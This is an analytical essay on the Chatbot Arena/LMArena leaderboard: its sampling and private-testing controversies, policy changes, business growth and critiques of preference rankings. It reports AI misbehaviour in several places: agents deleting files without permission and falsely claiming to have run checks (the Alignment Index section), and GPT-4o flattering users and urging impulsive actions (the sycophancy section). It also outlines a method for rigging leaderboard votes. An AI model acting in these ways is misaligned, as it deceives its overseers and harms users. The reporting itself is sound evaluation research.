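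Chiang and colleagues reweighted the votes, giving those on frequently drawn pairs less influence. This removes the effect and returns A's lead to 47 points, but it also gives a rarely shown pair a large weight, so luck in its few votes has more influence.

The public leaderboard may not always have used the correction. Huang and colleagues, who showed that removing two votes could change the leader, rebuilt the ranking following what they describe as the site's own practice. They gave each win or loss a weight of 2 and counted each tie as both a win and a loss, each with a weight of 1. Because these weights depended only on the outcome, their reconstruction did not correct for how often each pair of models met.

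How much unequal sampling biased the ranking depends on how badly the Bradley–Terry model fits real votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.8 million votes and found that it fits poorly when the two models being compared are closely related. Votes between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied, and votes between different models from one laboratory were 1.12 times as decisive. Yet correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. Bradley–Terry may fit poorly in other ways, but this is some evidence that unequal sampling did little to bias the ranking.

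### Who received the prompts

Giving a vote less weight doesn't undo a company's access to the prompt. Reweighting takes place after the vote, when both models have already answered and any company that runs its own model has received the prompt on its own servers.

According to Singh and colleagues, a provider that serves its model to the site through its own interface can collect every prompt the model receives. If another company hosts the model, the provider may have to rely on public data or ask LMArena for 20% of the data from its models' battles. A provider can also collect more prompts by entering more variants. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

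Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share of the data by counting how often its models had appeared in battles. Google had 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models had 8.9%. The public counts apparently leave out private tests, so companies that tested many variants may have received more data than estimated.

Comparing one company with 83 models from many companies mixes the treatment of each model with the number of models a company entered. The remaining 119 models in the audit were proprietary and had 61.4% of the data, an average of 0.52% each, compared with 0.36% for open-weight models and 0.22% for fully open-source models. The average proprietary model therefore received about 1.4 times as many prompts as the average open-weight one. The gap between large and small organisations was much wider. OpenAI, Google,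 Anthropic and Meta, which is known for open-weight models, together had 62.8% of the data, 68 times as much as leading academic and non-profit laboratories such as Stanford and Allen AI.

LMArena replied that the audit had put the share of open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The audit's figure covers only fully open-source models, while LMArena's also includes open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The audit's figures for open-source and open-weight models add up to 38.6%.

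The two sides may also have counted different units. Singh and colleagues counted appearances, two per battle. LMArena describes its figure as the share of battles "involving an open model", so a battle between Llama and GPT-4o would count fully as open, even though a proprietary model also received the prompt. If open models make up 38.6% of appearances and the site pairs models at random, about 62% of battles will include at least one. If 40.9% of battles included an open model, open models made up between 20% and 41% of appearances. Read literally, LMArena's figure is therefore consistent with a larger imbalance than the critics reported.

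### Training on Arena data

Unequal access matters for the ranking only if the data help a company raise its score. Arena prompts have peculiarities that a company might want to learn. Many visitors are developers, the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, and one released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

Singh and colleagues tested the value of the data as follows:

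1. They took a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters and made three copies.
2. They fine-tuned each copy for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, about 166,000 examples in all. Data from Arena battles made up none of the first copy's training mix, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.
3. They gave each copy the 500 prompts in ArenaHard, a set of difficult English requests taken from Chatbot Arena.
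4. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and chose the better one.
5. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled. The paper's widely repeated 112% gain refers to this relative increase, not to a rise in Arena score. Most of the gain came from the first 30% of Arena data. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about two percentage points, so chance variation in the prompts cannot explain the 19-point rise.

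LMArena objected that ArenaHard is not Chatbot Arena, and LMArena is right that the experiment does not establish a 112% gain on its site. ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts, and a language model judges the answers instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those from human votes. But that correlation was calculated across existing models of very different strength, so it doesn't show that a model trained on similar data will gain as much with human voters as with GPT-4o, which may simply favor the style of answer that such training produces.

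Singh and colleagues interpret the MMLU results as a sign of overfitting, since the models improved on ArenaHard but not elsewhere. This reading needs caution because they trained only one model on each data mix, and the loss of accuracy did not grow with the share of Arena data. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points with 30% Arena data but by only 0.6 with 70%. More importantly, MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and practice at answering open-ended requests would not obviously help with that. A better check would have used open-ended requests from outside Chatbot Arena. If the models had improved on those too, the Arena data would have made them better assistants in general.

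The experiment also may not isolate the advantage that large companies had. Battles contain other models' answers as well as prompts, and a small model can learn from a stronger model's answers. But a company whose model answers prompts through the company's own interface does not automatically see the opposing model's answer.

The result still supports the critics' case, because data from Arena battles made a small model much better at Arena-like prompts, as judged by another model, even without any tuning of the training recipe. A large company could gain more, because it may have far more of the data, or less, because a company with a popular chatbot already has plenty of prompts from its own users. Singh and colleagues think it likely that companies exploited the data, but they offer no direct evidence that any did.

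### How often prompts repeat

A company could gain more from old prompts if visitors often repeated them. Singh and colleagues checked 197,217 single-message conversations that Cohere's models had received from Chatbot Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates within each month cut the number of prompts by about 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March. The overlap between months was smaller. 7.3% of December's prompts reappeared word for word in January, or 9% including near-identical wording.

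*How Many User Prompts are New?*, a study by LMArena researchers Dunlap, Lu and colleagues, also found repetition. It examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and concluded that about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from a previous day. The audit reported less repetition between months, but it used a much stricter definition of a duplicate. Both studies converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The audit required a similarity above 0.95, while Dunlap and colleagues required 0.7. The studies also used different software, so these thresholds are not strictly comparable.

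Many repeated prompts are of little use to a company. Dunlap and colleagues found that 2.1% of prompts were versions of "hi", and that visitors often put one question to several pairs of models in a row. Other repeats were favourite tests, such as asking how many times r occurs in "strawberry", and these tests became more common when a new model came out. The site began limiting the influence of very common prompts in May 2024, according to LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024). In LMSYS's analysis of one model, *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), about 9% of prompts were duplicates, and removing them did not significantly change the model's win rate.

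Llama 3's result shows that duplicates did not happen to favour that model, but not how much a company could gain by preparing for them. Suppose 9% of next month's prompts are repeats, and a company studies them well enough to win 70% of those battles against an equal opponent while still winning half of the rest. Its overall win rate would rise to 51.8%, worth about 12 points, which would be enough to pass several rivals near the top of the leaderboard. This gain is an upper-end guess, since the 9% includes greetings and other prompts that offer little to learn from.

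### Which models the site retired

When the site retires a model, it removes the model from new battles, and the model stops collecting prompts. Singh and colleagues quote a policy that let the site retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three providers offered strictly better models at the same price or less. They complained that nobody outside could check this rule. It did not define a series or make clear whether one condition was enough, and an open-weight model has no single price.

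They counted a model as retired if it averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. By this measure the site had retired 205 of its 243 public models, although its published code listed only 47. The paper calls all 205 removals silent, but its other figures imply that only about 168 were. It reports that 86.6% of open-weight models and 87.8% of fully open-source ones, about 108 models in total, were silently removed, and that these made up 64% of all silent removals. The other 37 or so retired models were apparently on the official list.

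Chatbot Arena had retired 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. The gap between proprietary and open models is modest, and if licences made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance slightly less than one time in ten. Proprietary models also tended to have higher scores, and the site favoured high scorers, so it could have produced the gap without considering licences.

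The difference looks larger when measured by the share of models still active, which was 20% for proprietary models and 11% or 12% for open ones. By the count of 168, the site had silently dropped about half of all proprietary models and 87% of open ones.

Singh and colleagues suggested retiring the lowest-scoring 30% of models within each licence group. This would share prompts more evenly, but Chatbot Arena might have to retire a proprietary model while keeping an open one that voters liked less.

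### How retirement could change the ranking

A retired model keeps its old battles and its score, but voters might judge it differently today because visitors' requests change. In the audit's data, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian would have benefited from this change only if it was still in battles.

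Singh and colleagues illustrated the problem with four imaginary models and two kinds of task. They simulated 1,000 battles mostly on Task 1, then 1,000 mostly on Task 2. In one version all four models took part throughout, and in the other the site retired model D halfway. These were the win rates they assumed, with ties counted as half a win:

| Result | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 45% | 60% |
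| A beats C | 40% | 60% |
| A beats D | 60% | 80% |
| B beats C | 70% | 60% |
| B beats D | 90% | 20% |
| C beats D | 70% | 10% |

D does poorly on Task 1 but easily beats B and C on Task 2. In a simplified version of the simulation, with a complete switch between the tasks and equal numbers of battles for the available pairs, the final order is A, B, D, C if D stays and B, A, C, D if D is removed halfway. Removing D lowers its rank and raises those of B and C because its Task 2 wins over them never take place. A also misses its easy wins over D and so loses first place. The full simulation likewise ranked A and D too low and B and C too high.

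This proves that retiring a model can change the ranking of the remaining models as well as the retired one. It gives little indication of how often that happened, because the assumed changes are extreme, with C going from winning 70% of its battles with D to winning 10%.

Real votes suggest much more stability. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analyzed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors became more likely to reject both answers, but in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend (0.00 percentage points a month, standard error 0.13). On average, old battles still gave a fair idea of which model people preferred. However, an average can hide opposite changes in individual pairs, and these data end before some of the change in languages.

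In one clear case, new conditions affected some models more than others. In May 2025 LMArena launched an interface that let visitors continue a conversation with a new pair of models after voting. Both new models saw the previous winner's answer or, if nobody had won, each saw one of the two earlier answers. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that including votes from these later rounds lowered the scores of all Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the released Llama 4 Maverick. Models retired before the change had no such votes, so their scores were measured under different conditions.

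In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) cite retirement as a reason to study what happens when a model disappears from the data. They found that removing influential models could reorder much of a ranking. But they deleted all of a model's battles, whereas according to the audit, a retired model's old battles still count. Their result is therefore better evidence about erasing a model's history than about retiring the model.

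### Did the network break apart?

Models' scores can be compared only if a chain of battles links them, and Singh and colleagues warned that removing models could split the network into separate groups. Even when two groups have met, the software cannot compare them if one group won every battle, because the votes then put no upper limit on the gap between their scores. The researchers simulated 2,000 battles among seven models with known strengths. The calculated ranking matched the true one when all pairs could meet, but the four weakest models came out in the wrong order when only some pairs could.

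Singh, Nan and colleagues did not show that Chatbot Arena's network of battles had broken apart. Their paper says that it could "potentially" do so, and their later slides for the NeurIPS conference still describe this only as a possibility. A complete break is unlikely as long as old battles stay in the data and each new model meets some models that were already there, because those battles link it to the retired models through a chain of shared opponents.

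Long chains make comparisons less precise. If four independent links separate a new model from an old one, and each has a standard error of 6 points, the standard error of the whole comparison is √4 × 6, or 12 points. This is a reason to keep a few older models in regular battles, where they can link new models directly to old ones.

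## June 2025 to 2026: how Arena's rules and business changed

After the spring 2025 dispute, LMArena rewrote its rules several times, and by March 2026 it had shortened its name to Arena. It also began charging model developers for evaluations. The new rules addressed much of what went wrong with Llama 4 but barely changed private testing.

### The critics' five recommendations

The table compares the recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* with *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the latest version of Arena's policy. The policy is undated but mentions a service that opened in June 2026.

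| Recommendation | Arena's latest policy | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score, with no option to withdraw it | Only the provider receives the results of a private test, and it can withdraw the model | No |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Providers may test "multiple variants", as far as the system has room | No |
| Retire the same share of low scorers among proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models at its discretion, with no quotas by licence | No |
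| Choose the pairs where a vote would reduce uncertainty most | Public models have a "typically uniform" chance of selection, with adjustments | Partly |
| List every removal | A public list records the models that Arena has retired from battles | Yes |

Arena's list of removed models dates from 15 June 2025. Outsiders can now see which models Arena has removed, but they still can't check whether it applied a consistent rule. The policy gives three example reasons for retiring a model: the public can no longer use it, its series has a newer member, or several providers offer cheaper and strictly better models. These are only examples, so Arena may also retire a model for another reason.

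The 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) described sampling as "typically uniform" but still allowed extra battles for new and leading models. The latest version no longer mentions these extra battles but allows adjustments for "overall user experience", the reason LMArena gave in 2025 for favouring the best models, so the practice may have changed less than the wording. If Arena does sample uniformly, the critics lose little by not getting the rule they asked for, because that rule made the overall scores barely more precise in the founders' simulation.

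The uniform rule covers only public models. For private ones, Arena promises that every battle will include at least one public model and that at least 20% of battles will include no private model. Private models could therefore appear in up to 80% of battles and make up to 40% of all appearances. These limits would still allow a repeat of the day in early 2025 when a private Google model appeared in 34% of the battles that the critics' script recorded.

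Even when every model is sampled equally, a provider with ten models receives about ten times as many prompts as a provider with one. An older LMArena policy allowed it to share at most 20% of the votes after a private test. Both 2026 versions of the policy say Arena shares conversation data from these tests to help providers improve their models, and neither sets a limit.

Arena corrects the scores for uneven sampling. In July 2025 it announced in its changelog that it was using an improved version of the founders' reweighting, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. According to the policy, the scores "remain unbiased" however often each model appears. That claim is reasonable for uneven pairings, but reweighting doesn't correct for selection bias or for changes in visitors' requests after a model is retired.

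Arena also began filtering votes more strictly. A stronger filter for repeated prompts, introduced in July 2025, discards about 10% of votes and makes it harder to gain points by preparing for the most common questions. In September Arena began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

In March 2026 Arena started turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began counting these votes. Voters in these battles favoured the model shown on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry calculation, much as it does for style.

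### Preliminary scores

On 18 September 2025, LMArena began labelling models "preliminary" on the leaderboard if they had been tested privately before release. The label stays until the model has collected enough new votes. This rule is stricter than the one LMArena planned in the spring, which exempted providers that had tested ten models or fewer.

Arena doesn't say how many new votes are enough. It may list a score after as few as 1,000 votes, although it usually waits for more. With 1,000 votes in evenly matched battles, the standard error is about 11 points, so the best of ten identical variants would on average score about 17 points too high. The label warns careful readers about such a score, but the score the company announces on launch day is still uncorrected.

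Discarding the private votes would correct it, and Arena can do this. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four specialist leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason in its changelog, and its policy doesn't require such a recalculation for models that providers tested privately.

A provider also has more control over a private test than over a public one. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it completes the test and publishes the score. A provider can end a private test whenever it likes, and nobody else learns the result. Arena defends private testing in its FAQ by pointing out that companies already try many variations internally, and that the site lets the public take part. This is a good reason to allow the tests, but not to keep the results secret after the provider has released its chosen model.

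### Matching the released model

Arena's rules on early releases are aimed at the problem that Llama 4 exposed. A provider that wants a score on the leaderboard before general release must now do the following:

1. It makes the model available in Arena's Direct Chat, where visitors can choose a model by name.
2. It publicly commits to releasing the model elsewhere within two weeks of the score's publication.
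3. It confirms in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it will release.
4. It keeps the model accessible for at least 30 days.

If the provider misses the deadline, releases a different model or withdraws access too soon, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test it again. The 30-day minimum, up from two weeks, also applies to other newly launched models. It gives Arena time to collect new votes and outsiders time to run their own tests.

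Under these rules, Meta could not have kept second place with the experimental Maverick unless it had released that same version. Enforcement still depends heavily on providers being honest. Anyone can download an open-weight model and compare it with the one on the site, which is how the difference between the two Mavericks became obvious. But a closed model runs on the provider's servers, where a small change would be hard to detect.

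### The promise to release every vote

In its 2025 policy, LMArena promised that from 1 July it would share "100% of the arena vote data used for the public leaderboard", meaning the models' identities and the votes, so that anyone could reproduce the rankings. In both 2026 versions of the policy, Arena instead says it releases "a fraction of the data collected from the platform".

The FAQ says that Arena shares only "a portion" of its voting data, which is hard to reconcile with the promise. Arena could release a fraction of its data overall and still keep the promise, for example by publishing every vote but withholding most of the prompts and answers.

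The company's announced data releases also fall far short of 100%. In January 2026, LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reported 50 million votes since the previous May and 145,000 openly released battles, or about 0.3% of that total, although the total includes images and video, and some votes never count towards a ranking. Arena (2026) announced on its blog that it had published its ranking code, Arena-Rank, in December 2025 and the entire history of its leaderboards in April 2026.

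The history lets researchers see when a model's score changed, and the code lets them check the method. Without the full set of votes, however, they can't recalculate the current ranking, check what the filters removed, or measure how much votes from before a model's release affect its score. The policy's claim that "anyone can audit our leaderboard" with public data is too strong unless Arena has also released those votes.

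### From student project to $3.1 billion company

The Berkeley students who ran Chatbot Arena turned it into a company in 2025 and announced $100 million in initial funding in May, a few weeks after the critics published their audit. In September the company launched its first paid product, AI Evaluations, which gives model developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on visitors' feedback. Felicis, an investor in Arena, wrote that the world's leading model developers were using it and that revenue would exceed $25 million by the end of the year.

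The company raised another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Felicis led the round with the University of California's investment office. In June, Angelopoulos, one of those students and now chief executive, announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualised revenue had passed $100 million. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, attributes this revenue to the paid evaluation service. An annualised figure projects recent sales over a full year, so Arena had not necessarily earned $100 million by then. If the company based the figure on one month, sales that month were about $8 million.

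On 8 October Arena announced that it had raised a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round. The three rounds total $450 million.

### Ranking its own customers

The companies near the top of Arena's leaderboard are also the most likely buyers of its evaluations. Sacra, a research firm that analyses private companies for investors, describes this as a risk to public trust in *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*. Arena's business works only if people believe that nobody can buy a place on the public leaderboard, yet leading laboratories both compete there and pay for private testing before release. Sacra does not accuse Arena of having sold a rank.

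Arena answers that it is a neutral third party. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), a summary of a January 2026 interview, describes the company as "explicitly separate from the labs it evaluates". Angelopoulos calls the site free and independent, and argues that the public's votes help sustain it. In its October funding announcement, Arena said the world needs a neutral party to check whether AI is safe in real use and behaves as people expect.

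Arena's answer is fairly convincing on the crudest worry, that it would sell ranks. Voters don't know which companies are customers, and a proven sale could destroy the reputation that makes the evaluations valuable. But money could influence the leaderboard without changing any votes, because Arena also decides how many variants a provider may test and what it must disclose. Capping private variants would limit a service that customers value, and publishing the losing scores might make them less willing to use it. Of the recommendations, these two would have reduced selection bias the most, and Arena adopted neither. But it had resisted both before it had a paid product, so its refusal isn't evidence that customers influenced it.

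Customers may also gain an advantage from the data. Another report on the company, Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, compares Arena to Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, because Arena sells users' combined preferences back to the laboratories. In October 2026, Arena reported using 5 million of its own votes, together with explicit scoring criteria, to train image generators further. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard.

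This is more direct evidence than the critics' 2025 experiment because the judges were Arena's real voters rather than GPT-4o. However, it concerns images, not text, and the scoring criteria may account for part of the gain. Still, Arena used more than 30 times as many votes as the 145,000 battles it had counted as open data in January, so a competitor relying on the public data could not have done the same.

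### Agent Mode

On 4 June 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the company launched Agent Mode, in which a model carries out a whole job with tools such as web search and a command line. A visitor might upload sales figures and ask for a finished report. In its account of the method, Arena (2026) says that it ranks the agents without pairwise votes. The site assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens. The first version of the ranking used five signals:

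- whether the user clicked to approve or disapprove of the result
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist

For each signal, Arena calculates how much better a model does than the average across all models. If users approve 72% of one model's tasks and the average is 62%, the model scores +10 points. Arena then averages the model's scores across the signals. Without random assignment, a model might look bad only because people gave it harder tasks.

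The first three signals still depend on users' opinions, but the last two come from the software the agent is using. The signals also proved hard to define well. Under the original correction signal, an agent that made ten mistakes and fixed eight when asked would have scored 80%, while an agent that made a single mistake and failed to fix it would have scored zero. In September Arena changed the signal to cover every turn it could judge, so that an agent also gets credit for being right the first time. In October it replaced the recovery signal because an agent whose commands never failed had received no credit.

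The agent ranking also reports the actual cost per task, which the critics of 2020 had wanted leaderboards to include. In August 2026 Arena (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at +12.19% and $1.78 per task, and a version of GPT-5.5 at +7.73% and $0.74. Arena found that some models with lower list prices cost more in practice, for instance because they took more steps, so the per-task figures are more useful than list prices.

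### The Alignment Index

Arena launched the Alignment Index on 8 October 2026 to measure failures in agent sessions that users may never notice, even when they approve of the result. It counts unauthorised actions, statements attributed to the wrong source, and "deceptive completion", in which an agent falsely claims to have finished its work. The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena found that newer generations did better, but that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. IT之家 reports that several OpenAI models ranked near the top and that Claude Opus 5.5 ranked sixth.

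On 3 December Arena added a safety ranking that uses neither votes nor live sessions. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one to 15 open-weight models five times, running them as agents in a sealed environment. Other models then judged whether the agents had complied. On average the agents complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

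Repeating a request made M3.1 Flash more likely to comply at least once, and over five attempts it did so for 68.3% of the requests. If its chance of complying had been 44.2% on every attempt at every request, the figure would have been about 95%, so it must have refused some requests much more consistently than others. Arena calls the ranking a preview and plans to test closed models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, in the same way.

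## 2025–2026: does a high preference rank mean a more useful model?

In 2024 the founders of Chatbot Arena called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric", and in 2025 LMArena defended private testing as a way for providers to find their best models. On this view, a model that pleases millions of visitors has improved. Critics reply that people vote quickly, on single answers, and reward whatever appeals to them in the moment. Landgrebe and Smith conclude in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users, not how it performs in "sustained, consequential, multi-turn tasks".

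The 2025 audit of Chatbot Arena found that large companies had more private tests and more data. It did not compare highly ranked models with others on long or important tasks. Critics who cite the audit may be right that a high preference rank doesn't mean a more useful model, but the audit doesn't establish this.

Much of the research on Arena-style rankings concerns whether another round of votes, or another set of entrants, would produce the same order. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), for example, reports that adding ten copies of a well-chosen model can lift another model's rank, usually by one to seven places and in one case from 19th to 4th. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) warns firms that a leader's raw score overstates how well it will perform, and estimates that halving the overstatement takes about four times as many test tasks.

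Such results matter to a company that wants to advertise first place, but they are much less informative about usefulness. A perfectly stable ranking could still favor models for their charm. And if two models are so close that their order keeps changing, a user loses little by picking the wrong one.

### Random votes, hostile votes and honest disagreement

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, asked how much damage bad votes could do. They took about 55,000 public Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models and treated them as correct. Then they replaced some with random votes, to imitate visitors who click without caring, or with votes for one chosen model, to imitate a developer who cheats. These are the ranks of the three models they followed:

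| Model | Original rank | With 10% random votes | With 10% hostile votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b | 36 | 41 | 29 |

Random votes moved one model up five places, another down five, and left the third where it was. These shifts look like noise, as expected, because random votes favour no model and pull every win rate towards 50%. If model A would win 64% of its battles with model B without random votes, a lead of 100 points, then 10% random votes reduce its win rate to 62.6% and its lead to about 90 points, but A stays ahead. The three models also had few votes. Together they appeared in less than 10% of the data, or under 2,000 battles each on average, which gives a margin of error of at least 15 points. With more votes, the same share of random votes would change the order less. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody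 knows the real share.

Hostile votes are worse because they all shift the ranking in the same direction. To cast them, a cheat must recognise its own model behind the label "Model A". Zhao and colleagues did this by checking whether each token in an answer was one to which the target model assigned a high probability. The method caught at least 91% of the target's answers and wrongly flagged 10% to 13% of other models' answers.

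Those false alarms make the attack less effective against a rarely shown model. If the target writes 2 of every 100 answers, the method flags about 2 correctly and 12 wrongly, compared with about 18 correctly and 10 wrongly if it writes 20. A new model may well appear that often. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a script to cast 100 votes on the live site, and the site's bot detection did not stop it. All the votes were ties, to avoid favouring any model. A fifth of the answers came from two Yi-Lightning models that the public first heard of two days later. Arena has since tightened its filters, so the test is evidence about the site in 2024.

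Zhao and colleagues' smallest experiment is the most relevant to usefulness. They recruited four computer science undergraduates and gave them unlimited time to compare answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students judged the answers on thesis, organisation, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style. Zhao and colleagues measured the students' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across four pairs of models and the five qualities.

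So careful people with clear instructions barely agreed, even when comparing GPT-3.5 with the much newer GPT-4o. The Berkeley students who checked facts for the site's founders had agreed far more often, but they were comparing GPT-4-Turbo with weaker models on a random mixture of prompts. Four students are a tiny sample, but the result is a reason not to treat a vote as wrong just because an expert would have voted differently. On some questions there may be no answer that is better for everyone, as one would expect from the utility model of 2020.

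### Surge AI's review of 500 votes

Surge AI reviewed 500 Chatbot Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* notes that public benchmarks help Surge sell data and evaluation products, so Surge would gain if laboratories stopped trusting free votes from the public.

Still, in both of its published examples, voters preferred an answer with a factual error. In one, a visitor asked about baking pans, and the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer explained the difference. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a cook who trusted the winning answer and substituted one for the other would have either nearly twice as much batter as the pan should hold or about half as much. In the other example, the winning answer said that Dorothy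 speaks a line in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, but she says it when she arrives in Oz.

These are failures of usefulness as well as stability. But two chosen examples can't show how often voters reward a false answer, and the 52% figure is hard to interpret because Surge AI does not explain how it picked the votes, who judged them, or whether a disagreement meant preferring the opposite answer. If a visitor voted for a tie and a reviewer slightly preferred one answer, that could count as a disagreement even though nobody had believed a false claim.

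If every disagreement was instead a reversal, voters would have done slightly worse than chance. That might happen with closely matched models, but it can't be true of votes in general, since voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13b in 81% of battles in the founders' data. Surge AI also asserts, without offering measurements, that visitors skim for two seconds. It says the site has no quality control, but the site has filters for bots, repeated prompts and abnormal voting.

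A better study would publish its sampling method, use several independent judges per answer, and separate factual errors from differences of taste. It would also report results by subject, because voters may judge a birthday poem well but a tax calculation poorly, and a single overall percentage would not show this.

### When OpenAI trained on its users' approval

The clearest evidence that a model can gain approval without becoming more useful comes from ChatGPT, not Arena. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to please users at the expense of helping them. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

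OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

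OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model looked good before release, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial on a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Such trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, usage, and side-by-side preferences between two answers, which are very close to Arena votes. Some of the company's expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

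OpenAI could see the data and was admitting something against its own interest, so its account deserves more weight than a rival's complaint. It shows that a model can win users' approval in tests and still be worse for them by its maker's standards. The cause is less certain, because OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and published no figures for the size of each effect. It also noted that the approval signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

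Arena's visitors, unlike ChatGPT's users, know they are comparing models and see two answers together. They are also less likely to be asking for advice about their own lives over many days. But Arena's voters also favoured a very positive tone, which is not one of the four features that style control adjusts for.

User feedback also helped to reveal the problem. OpenAI monitored it, along with other signals, over the weekend after the release, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. People's opinion of a model after using it for a while may therefore be a better guide to its usefulness than their opinion of one answer. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, raises a further difficulty by conceding that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

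### A game between developers

Sycophancy was an accident, but a provider may also tune a model for a test on purpose. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies when such tuning makes rankings unreliable. Hardt's earlier defence of benchmark rankings relied largely on models that shared a training set, but developers of language models choose their own data, so they can prepare for a particular test.

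Chen and colleagues treat the situation as a game. The organiser moves first and announces how the test will work. The developers then decide, all at once, how much extra tuning to do for it. Each wants to maximise:

U = reward for rank − cost of extra tuning

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no developer could gain by changing only its own. If the game has one, the competition can stabilize.

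The results depend on several assumptions:

- Extra tuning costs more and more, and each further unit improves the score by less.
- With equal tuning, a better model gets a higher score.
- The higher the target score, the harder it is for a weaker model to make up the difference by tuning, or at least it never gets easier.
- Developers know one another's true quality, and luck plays no part in the ranking.

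Under these assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that if an equilibrium exists, it ranks the models by quality and nobody does any extra tuning. The difficulty is that one may not exist. It exists only if, for every pair of neighbours in the ranking,

cost for the lower model to overtake ≥ extra reward for the higher rank

Suppose first place is worth 60 more than second, and the developer of the second-best model could take it by spending 10 on tuning. It would do so, the leader would tune a little to get back in front, and the two would keep responding to each other until overtaking cost more than 60. At that point the weaker developer does best to spend nothing. But then the leader has no reason to spend anything either, and if it doesn't, overtaking costs 10 again, so no pair of spending choices is stable.

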